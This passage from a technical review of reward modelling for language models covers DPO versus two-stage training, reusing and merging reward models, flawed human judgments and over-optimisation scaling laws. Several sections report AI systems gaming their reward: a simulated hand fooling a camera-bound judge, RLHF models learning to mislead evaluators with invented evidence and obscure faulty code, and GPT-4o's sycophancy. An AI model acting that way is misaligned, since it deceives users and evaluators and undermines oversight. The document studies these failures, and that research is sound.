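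The reward model adds no information about the objective, as the objection says, but two-stage training adds an assumption. It considers only policies that are best for some fairly simple reward. If the true objective is simple, this assumption excludes many wrong policies that fit the comparisons equally well. Swamy and colleagues proved that two-stage training matches direct training restricted to this smaller set of policies, as long as the network can represent all of those policies. They know of no practical way to impose the restriction except by training a reward model first.

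DPO doesn't get the same benefit, although its policy implies a reward. That reward is built from the probability of each next word, and how good a next word is depends on everything that could follow it. Reinforcement learning solves the hard problem of turning a reward into such probabilities. DPO fits the probabilities directly, so the policy has to learn the solution to that problem from the comparisons.

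Judging summaries seems easier than writing them. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters picked the best summaries from a policy with 6.9 billion almost as well as a reward model the same size as the policy. Making the reward model much larger than the policy didn't help.

The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as producing. To test this, the researchers first cut the summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan. DPO reached 21.9%, and adding a two-stage round raised this only to 23.2%. They then replaced human preference with a ROUGE score, measured against a human-written summary withheld from the models. A perfect reward model would have to encode the hidden summary, and a policy that encoded it could copy it out. Here the two-stage round lowered the score slightly, from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of DPO raised it to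 0.358.

These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the explanation. But both tasks also differ from ordinary summarisation in other ways, including who supplied the labels. Another test is less conclusive. With enough comparisons to fully determine the right policy, a reward model should offer no advantage, so the gap should eventually close. In the original version of the study, it stayed at 10 to 12 points as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues infer that the available data fall far short of what the policy needs. That may be true, but the gap would also stay constant if the explanation were wrong.

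Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer a rival account in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They too found that rewards implied by a policy generalise worse than ordinary reward models, even with the same data, loss and language model. They attribute the gap mainly to reliance on superficial cues in the wording, and report evidence against other explanations. This is plausible because an implied reward depends on the probabilities of the exact words, which can differ greatly between two paraphrases of the same answer. If they are right, the gap comes from how the score is derived from the network, and a better design for implied rewards might close it. Swamy and colleagues' account implies instead that the gap would persist wherever producing an answer is harder than judging one.

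When human comparisons are scarce and responses are long, a developer has reason to use the comparisons to train a reward model. The evidence for this comes from small models on one main task, with GPT-4o used in place of people. Dropping the reward model also does not prevent over-optimisation, which affects direct methods too.

### Training a new agent on an old reward

A reward model can help train a policy without fully specifying the objective on its own. If it did specify the objective, a developer could freeze it, discard the agent trained alongside it and train a new agent to do the same job. This would be useful when a better learning algorithm or a larger network became available. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) tried this on small simulated tasks, and the new agents often failed.

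Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running fast without wasting effort. They followed much the same procedure as Christiano and colleagues, with 2,000 synthetic comparisons of short clips. A program collected the comparisons while the original agent trained. The researchers varied the length of that training from 1 million to 8 million time steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they learned ten reward models, froze them, and trained five agents from scratch on each.

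Longer training made the original agents better and the new agents worse, by the true reward. In an example with 8 million steps, most of the clips showed a robot that already ran well. In one with 1 million, the clips ranged from poor running to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that, with longer training, the reward model fitted the fine differences between good clips and learned little about how to get from bad running to good. The original agent had already made that improvement under earlier versions of the reward model. A new agent has only the final version, which gives poor guidance while the agent still runs badly.

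The fault was easier to see in a second environment, where an agent moves around a grid of 20 by 20 squares, divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and earns reward for staying in the inside half. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little about the outside. With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. The reward models had assigned high rewards to some outside squares for no good reason, and those squares attracted the new agents. When the researchers averaged five reward models, these mistaken rewards shrank and every new agent did at least as well as its original.

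Averaging barely changed the performance of the original agents, so testing only those agents would have made the single and averaged reward models look equally good. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) had described the same kind of failure in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, in which optimising a wrongly learned reward takes the policy away from the reward model's training data, to behaviour with a high learned reward but a low true one. They found that irrelevant features, noisy preferences and an incomplete view of the situation can all make it worse.

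In a simpler grid, McKinney and colleagues found that training the original agent for longer did not harm the new agents, even though the learned reward drifted further from the true one by a standard measure of distance. They don't claim that reuse always fails. All their environments were simple, and they say the causes of failure may differ in larger tasks. They note that an earlier study of Atari games found similar failures in a test described in half a page.

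There is little later evidence. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also trained new policies on finished rewards. The policies came close to the best possible performance in three environments, but on a glucose-monitoring task performance got worse with much longer training. The study started with a reward that a person had written and used preferences only to learn a correction to it, so it isn't a replication. Much of the specification therefore didn't come from the preferences, which may be why the reward worked better when reused.

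McKinney and colleagues conclude that a method whose reward works only for the original agent is a way of learning a policy, with the reward as a training aid. This fits the definition of a sufficient reward model, which refers to a particular reference policy and stopping point. A reward model can be sufficient for an agent that starts with competent behaviour but useless for one that starts with random behaviour. Language models are in a better position than the simulated robots because a new policy normally starts from a competent model, but a reward model that suits one policy may still not suit another.

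### Putting the judge inside the policy

If the reward model belongs with one policy anyway, a developer might merge the two, as DeepSeek did when it had its policy judge its own responses. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares merging with using separate reward models. It argues for merging because a frozen reward model stays the same while the policy improves, and so comes to limit the policy. A single model could improve at both responding and judging, and would be simpler to run.

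URPO mixes three kinds of training data. On mathematics and programming problems, a program checks the answer. On preference data, the model reads a question with several responses and writes a score for each. Its reward for judging is Kendall's τ, which compares its ranking with the recorded one:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

With four responses there are six pairs, so getting five right and one wrong earns (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. For each open-ended instruction, the model writes eight responses, scores them itself, and trains on those scores. Lu and colleagues leave out the open-ended instructions for the first 100 steps so that the model learns to judge responses before it trains on its own scores.

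They compared URPO with the same kind of training with a separate generative reward model. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4o to judge how well a model follows instructions, and the mathematics score is an average over several benchmarks. OctoThinker is a version of Llama 3.1 with extra training in reasoning.

| Starting model | Instructions, separate judge | Instructions, URPO | Mathematics, separate judge | Mathematics, URPO |
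|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.24 | 44.84 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.77 | 39.25 | 39.75 | 39.57 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.15 | 41.49 | 26.42 | 27.43 |

URPO improved instruction following with all three models, but its gain in mathematics was clear only with Qwen2.5. Training on plain Llama 3.1 became unstable and collapsed, so the researchers used OctoThinker instead. The method therefore depends on a starting model that is already fairly capable.

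Lu and colleagues also report that URPO produces a better judge than the reward model it replaces, scoring 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench, a test of how well a model picks the better response. Their abstract gives this score alongside the 44.84 for following instructions on AlpacaEval, but the two come from different training runs. The model that scored 85.15 as a judge trained without open-ended instructions, so it never graded its own work, and it scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval. Its training also included reasoning problems, while the separate reward model trained only on preference data. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning problems would improve a standalone reward model too, so a fairer comparison would train both judges on the same data. The extra data may not fully explain the higher score, however, because a run without reasoning problems, in which the model did grade itself,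 still reached 84.70.

Without the preference data, the RewardBench score fell to 62.39, not far above the untrained model's 57.22. Merging the two models therefore eliminates one network, but training the judge still requires human preference judgments.

It also means that the reward changes throughout training. A developer can test a frozen reward model before using it and later score old and new responses by the same standard. With URPO, an update meant to improve the responses also changes how the model scores them, so a rise in its scores could mean better responses or more lenient scoring. URPO also sets the penalty for leaving the reference policy to zero, so nothing in the objective keeps the model near behaviour that people have compared. Lu and colleagues rely on a continuing supply of preference data to keep the scoring accurate. They tested the result with automated benchmarks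 and did not ask people to compare the final responses.

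## What human judgments can and cannot teach a reward model

A reward model can be good enough only if the human judgments it learns from reflect the true objective and determine the reward precisely enough. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind from the same people can't guarantee either condition.

### Judges who can't see enough

In OpenAI's 2017 robot experiments, a human judge watched from one camera angle as a simulated robot hand tried to grasp an object. The hand learned to stop between the camera and the object, and the judge mistook this for a grasp. The researchers then drew thick white lines in the scene so that judges could estimate depth, which fixed this particular problem.

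A more accurate reward model would not have helped, because the judge preferred the fake grasp. *When your AIs deceive you* describes the general risk that training on evaluators' feedback can encourage bad behaviour if that behaviour can look better to them than it is. The white lines worked because somebody noticed the trick and knew what the judge was missing. Both are harder to do with a long document or a complicated program.

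In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens with language models. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers could count the judges' mistakes because they already had reliable answers from readers with no time limit and from full sets of program tests.

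They trained the question-answering model against two reward models in turn, one fitted to human evaluations of such arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. This score correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 versus 0.63).

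| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training against the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

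But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code and report, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that during training the software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the passage. As a result, the policy could not learn to be right, and the reward models could not distinguish true arguments from plausible ones.

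Chandna and colleagues repaired the question task for the general reward model by using the full passages, a newer language model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they put the shortened passages back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on both the missing text and other details. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short.

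Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many training systems shorten texts, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source. That is reasonable to study, but their original paper presented the set-up as ordinary practice. The experiment is good evidence that a model can fool people when its reward had no access to the facts, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

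### Judges who like the wrong thing

A judge can also see everything relevant and still reward the wrong quality. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished about a day later.

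OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The GPT‑4o update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account gives the weights or measures how much sycophancy increased, and the update also changed the use of memory and recent data. The button signal therefore probably contributed, but OpenAI hasn't published a test that isolates its effect.

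The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This test relied on much the same judgments as the new training signal, so a bias toward flattery in those judgments would make the model look better in both. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before release, and it released the model based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

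Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small bias in the judgments can become a large one in the policy. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and suppose for simplicity that all responses agreeing with the user earn one reward and all responses correcting the user earn another. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives

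new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(reward gap / β).

Suppose the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, and judges pick the agreeing response in 62% of pairs where only one response agrees. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that 62% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.5. The best policy then agrees 40% of the time with β = 0.5 and 97% of the time with β = 0.1. At the lower β, a mild preference among judges becomes nearly constant agreement, though real training may stop well short of the best policy.

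Rewards also vary within each group, so the outcome depends on the average of e^(reward/β) in each. Under a weak penalty, a few flattering responses with very high scores can decide the result, even if corrections score better on average. The fitted reward also depends on more than the size of the majority among judges. Suppose 55% of judges favour agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but 95% favour the correction in the tenth. The average log-odds of favouring agreement are about −0.11, so the fitted reward favours correction on average.

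To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues took a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection increased agreement with the wrong answer on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

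The researchers also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the response, as with a thumbs-up button, because people who hold a false belief tend to favour answers that agree with it. They haven't tested this, but if it is right, paid judges who rate other people's conversations should produce less sycophantic reward models than users do.

Ratings can encourage empty or misleading language by mistake, as well as flattery. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On a test set about selling products, the same training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

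### Choices with little behind them

Some judgments may not express a settled preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had people compare unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapped their recorded choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, which suggests that asking judges to review their own answers is a weak check. The result doesn't show that 91% of choices are arbitrary, because some participants may have had a real preference and then forgotten it.

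*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) says that people may have no opinion about routine material, such as standard greetings. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. The paper suggests asking for some judgments twice and varying the order of the options to find items with unstable answers. Purely random answers mostly just increase the amount of data needed. Answers that depend on order or wording are worse, because the reward model can learn that dependence as if it were part of the objective.

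### What perfect comparisons leave open

Suppose now that every judgment is sound and that the supply is unlimited. Because only differences in reward count, the comparisons still leave the zero point open, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. Imagine a reward model that scores two answers to a medical question 5 and 4, and two limericks 1 and 0. Another scores the medical answers 1 and 0 and the limericks 5 and 4. Both predict that people will choose the better answer in each pair 73% of the time. In general, any amount that depends only on the prompt can be added to the reward,

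r′(prompt, response) = r(prompt, response) + f(prompt),

and no comparison between responses to the same prompt will reveal the difference.

This is usually harmless for training, because the policy doesn't choose its prompts and the added amount cancels when the algorithm compares responses to the same prompt. But it means a developer can't use the scores as absolute measures of quality, for example to conclude from the two scores above that the policy is better at medicine than at limericks, or to have the system stay silent whenever its best answer scores below zero.

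Adding a constant to the reward can also change behaviour when an agent earns a reward at every step. If people only compare clips of the same length, adding 1 to the reward for each step changes none of the predicted choices. But in a game that the agent can end early, the extra reward gives it a reason to keep playing, whatever happens in the game.

The scale of the reward is open too. Let V be how much a judge values a response and let s measure how erratic the judge is, so that

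P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−((V_A − V_B)/s)).

A value gap of 1 with s = 1 gives the same choices as a value gap of 10 with s = 10. The standard fit sets s to 1. Multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change which response is best, but it changes how strongly the policy favors it. In the earlier example of two summaries with β = 0.5, doubling the reward gap would raise the better summary's share from 88% to 98%. The developer therefore has to set β using something other than the comparisons.

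The problem is worse when judges are more reliable about some things than others. Suppose 95% of judges reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake in favour of an otherwise identical one, but only 60% reject one with a wrong drug dose, because many don't notice the error. The fitted reward gaps are 2.9 for the spelling mistake and 0.4 for the dose, so the reward model penalises the spelling mistake about seven times as much. If it adds up such differences, it will score a correctly spelled response with a dangerous dose above one with the right dose and a spelling mistake. Comparing responses with these two faults directly could correct this, but only if judges notice the wrong dose.

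### Pooling judges who disagree

Developers normally combine comparisons from many people without telling the reward model who made each choice. Suppose three people compare responses A and B. Two of them value A at 1 and the third values it at −10, while all three value B at 0. If each always chooses the response they value more, A wins two-thirds of the comparisons, and the fitted reward gap is

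ln((2/3)/(1/3)) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in favour of A.

But A's mean value is (1 + 1 − 10)/3 = −2.67, well below B's. If the third person had valued A at −0.1 instead, the choices would have been the same, but A's mean value would have been 0.63. No algorithm that uses only these choices can rank A and B correctly in both cases.

Training then magnifies the majority's preference. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy writes A 1,024 times for every B, even though a third of the judges strongly objected to A.

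Inconsistent judges would reveal a little more about how strong their preferences are, since people make fewer mistakes when they care a lot. If all three people followed the Bradley–Terry model, A would win 48.7% of comparisons and the fitted reward would favour B, as the mean does, but by only 0.05. If the third person instead valued A at −3, A would win 50.3% of comparisons and the fitted reward would favour A, even though A's mean of −0.33 would still be lower than B's.

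Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the judge's identity as one kind of hidden context, which is anything that affects the choices but isn't in the reward model's input. Other kinds include the judge's mood, or which of several instructions the judge was following. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a sufficiently flexible model, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

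The Borda count can go against both the mean value and the majority. Suppose three judges out of five value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the other two value A at 0, B at 2 and C at 1. The mean values are 6 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, and a majority prefers A to each of the others. But A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of them, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The fitted reward therefore puts B first. Without C in the data, it would have put A first, so the ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses people compared.

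This averaging also gives judges a reason to lie. If the three who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues draw this point from a long-known weakness of the Borda count. The incentive to lie would matter most where users know their feedback trains the system.

The fit does rank responses by mean value if the variation due to hidden context has the same distribution for every response and is independent between them. Ordinary lapses of attention may come close to meeting this condition. Real disagreements often don't, because they concern some responses much more than others. A hypothetical example in the paper is an admissions adviser for students, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Leaving the grant out is slightly better for most students and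 much worse for those who need it.

The mean can be disputed as a standard. It requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings, and it lets one person with extreme views outweigh many others. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be dangerous. Their result shows that standard reward modelling combines people's preferences by a particular voting rule, whether or not the developer meant to choose one.

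The researchers also tested hidden context in a real dataset, Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot responses. One part was judged on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both isn't given the standard used for each comparison. The researchers gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. In each pair, one response was safe and the other provided the harmful help.

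| Reward model | Comparisons used | Preferred the response that gave in | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The researchers propose distributional models as a remedy. Such a model predicts a range of possible values for each response instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something hidden affects the judgments, and a developer can then use a cautious score from the bottom of the range, here the lowest 1%. This roughly halved the standard model's failures but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The researchers didn't train a policy against these scores, so the figures describe only the reward models' rankings. The method can flag a disagreement,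 but it can't recover how strongly each side feels because it still learns from comparisons alone.

### Telling a mistake from a preference

A user who gives a thumbs-up to flattery may value flattery, or may value honest advice and have mistaken the flattery for it. Because the thumbs-up is the same in both cases, inferring what people want from their choices requires an assumption about how well they choose.

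Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem in general form. They describe a person's behaviour as the result of applying a planner to a reward,

behaviour = planner(reward),

where the planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour. Even with perfect knowledge of it in every situation, the observer can explain it by any reward at all, by pairing that reward with a suitable planner. The person might be a perfect planner who wants to do exactly what they do, a perfectly bad planner who wants the opposite, or someone who wants nothing and acts from habit.

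Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't identify their real reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any explanation contains enough information to generate the behaviour. A short extra piece of code can turn that behaviour into each of the three absurd explanations, so all three are close to the simplest possible. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so an explanation with the real reward and one with its exact opposite are about equally simple.

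They argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated because it has to specify human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is qualitative, and the proof about simplicity assumes a reasonable programming language. But the central point, that behaviour alone doesn't separate goals from errors, doesn't depend on either.

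Reward modelling gets around this by assuming, in the Bradley–Terry model, that people choose the better response more often than the worse one, which rules out the perfectly bad planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because no observation of behaviour can establish them, and they note that people must share many of them to understand one another. The assumption is sensible for most comparisons of summaries, but it fails where judges make the same mistake most of the time, and the reward model then learns the mistake as a preference. Wen and colleagues could call their judges wrong only because they also had answers from people with more time and trusted those answers more.

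### Helping the judge

One way to address these difficulties is to give people better tools for judging. Leike and colleagues proposed doing this in stages, a method they call recursive reward modelling. People first train an agent on a task they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge a second agent's work on a harder task, the second agent helps them judge a third, and so on. The agents might provide summaries, relevant facts or solutions to smaller problems.

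The main example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. People would take far too long to read and assess every draft, so assistant agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People can judge how well the assistants do each of these smaller tasks and use those judgments to train them. For an agent that writes research papers, another agent would check whether the experiments were done properly and whether the paper reports them accurately.

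The proposal relies on Leike and colleagues' premise that judging a result is often easier than producing one, which they support with an analogy from computer science. Finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start can take a very long time, but checking a proposed route is quick. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are similarly harder to solve than to check. The analogy is loose because it assumes that each agent finds the best possible answer, which trained agents don't. It also concerns problems with an exact test for success, and there is no such test for a novel.

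There was some early evidence that assistance works. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which named recursive reward modelling as the basis of the company's main approach, reports that people found 50% more flaws in summaries when a model supplied critical comments. This held even for summaries that people had written to be deliberately misleading. But people who find more flaws may still reach the wrong verdict, and summaries are an easier case than work people can't check without help, because they can check a summary alone if they have the time.

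Leike and colleagues themselves note an exception to the premise. Answering a yes-or-no question takes one word, but judging the answer may require solving the whole problem. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce. Wen and colleagues used a task of this form, in which judges saw two possible answers and an argument for one of them. The arguments often misled the judges. But the judges had only three minutes and no assistant, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on explanations alone than against the full proposal.

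Paul Christiano gives drawing an original picture as an example of a task that is harder to judge than to do. An agent can look at one existing picture and copy it with a few changes, but a judge who wants to rule out copying may have to consider every existing picture. Unlike the agent, the judge doesn't know how the picture was made, so Christiano suggests showing the judge that process or training the agent to explain it. Training the agent to explain creates a conflict, because an honest explanation would sometimes lower its reward.

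The helpers can also be wrong. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors in one agent lead to larger errors in the next, and OpenAI lists amplifying an assistant's biases as one limitation of its approach. In Wu's experiments with 15 language models as judges, the models failed to detect more than half of the swapped choices when their earlier reasoning was no longer in view, and they almost always accepted the swaps under explicit social pressure. An assistant that yields this easily could confirm a person's mistake instead of correcting it.

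Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, raised a more basic objection when the proposal appeared. He argued that human judgment is reliable only in a limited range of situations, much like a machine-learning model trained on limited data. A capable AI system could change a person's surroundings so quickly that their judgments no longer made sense, and a system trained to satisfy those judgments would follow them anyway. Better summaries wouldn't help a person whose values give no sensible answer to the question.

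DeepMind's researchers agreed that the problem was important but considered it outside the scope of the paper, which dealt with aligning one agent to one user. They thought people who supply judgments need at least to recognise when their judgment is unreliable, and then seek help or hand over to some other process. Dai replied that the two problems can't be neatly separated. If a user's judgments are sound in some situations and close to random in others, it isn't clear what it would mean for an agent to be aligned with that user, and fitting a reward model to all of the judgments alike doesn't resolve this.

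## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a learned reward

A policy can get worse if it is trained too hard against a reward model, even when the human judgments used to fit that model are sound. Stiennon and colleagues found this with their early reward model. They trained policies with different KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened, the average reward rose, but the labellers' preference for the policies' summaries rose at first and then fell.

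One of these policies ended up 250 nats from the reference policy, compared with 14 and 18 for the ones the researchers ultimately used. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate and a jealous partner repeated much of the same wording, and most ended by begging for help. The researchers found a related flaw in a reward model of the same size, 1.3 billion parameters. They took summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The reward model scored the version with the added question higher about 66% of the time.

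The learned reward was still a better target for optimization than ROUGE, which is a fixed formula. With best-of-N selection up to N = 2,048, summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving at a smaller N, and at a much lower quality, than summaries chosen by any of the reward models.

### Replacing the human judge with a model

Each point on a curve like this needs many human comparisons, so Stiennon and colleagues could measure only a few. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model. They treated its score as the true objective, which they could then measure as often as they liked. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on following instructions.

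The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-N or the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and scored the responses with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

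Here is what happened to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of 12 million parameters:

| N | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
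| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as the sample grows, because a larger sample contains everything the smaller one did. The gold score jumps around on a single question, but its average over many questions follows a smooth curve that rises to a peak and then declines.

Over-optimisation is different from overfitting, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* of his course on training language models. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy has become better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but that reward no longer tracks what the designers want.

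### Two formulas and where they peak

Gao and colleagues express the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The square root is a natural choice. Suppose the scores of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a developer can train on the true score. The best policy under a KL penalty, as in the derivation of DPO, weights each response by e^(t × score), which raises the average score by tσ² and costs t²σ²/2 nats. Eliminating t gives

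gain = σ × √(2 × KL).

Quadrupling the KL divergence therefore doubles the gain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model with independent, normally distributed rewards, no policy can gain more than this for a given KL divergence, whatever proxy reward it is trained on.

With an imperfect proxy, the gain bends away from this ideal. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit their results:

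best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the average gold score, α controls the initial rise, and β controls how quickly the gains turn into losses. Both α and β depend on the reward model and must be measured.

For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

d = α/(2β), KL = α²/(4β²), R = α²/(4β).

Suppose, with made-up values, that α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold score then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or N ≈ 148. Best-of-8 already reaches 0.80, so the next 140 samples add 0.20. At N = 60,000 the score has fallen to 0.66, and it reaches zero, the level of the reference policy, at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. The reward model still counts as sufficient below that number, but using more than 148 samples takes more compute and gives worse answers.

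For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, and the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), KL = e^(2α/β − 2), R = βe^(α/β − 1).

With the same values of α and β, this peak would be at about 403 nats, so coefficients fitted to one method can't be used in the formula for the other. The decline is also more gradual with reinforcement learning. A best-of-N policy falls back to the reference policy's score at 4 times the KL divergence of its peak, while a reinforcement learning policy does so at about 7.4 (e²) times the KL divergence of its peak.

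The researchers tried several formulas and kept the two that fitted best, without deriving either from a theory. A prediction made in advance is therefore more convincing evidence than the fit. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the results of a later experiment up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats) well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold for very light training. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) removed this defect but made the predictions for heavy training substantially worse.

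There is now a partial derivation of the best-of-N shape. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show that for light optimisation of any fixed proxy,

gain ≈ A√KL + B × KL,

which has the same form as αd − βd² when B is negative. They studied the reweighting by e^(t × score) described above, with the proxy's score in place of the true one. A equals √2 times the correlation between the proxy and human-judged quality, times the standard deviation of that quality. B depends on whether the items with extreme proxy scores are better or worse than average, with a correction for lopsided scores. Two proxies can therefore have the same correlation with human judgment and still produce different curves. The derivation covers only the start of the curve, and a negative B means that the gains begin to level off, not that a fall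 must follow.

### Larger reward models and larger policies

With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 comparisons, the gold score peaked higher when the reward model was larger. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every reward model, while β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of reward model size.

A modest fall in β moves the peak much further out. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at 7.4 nats. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.4, the peak moves to about 20 nats, but the score there is only about a third higher, at 1.79. More comparisons also raised the gold scores, although their effect on α and β was less regular.

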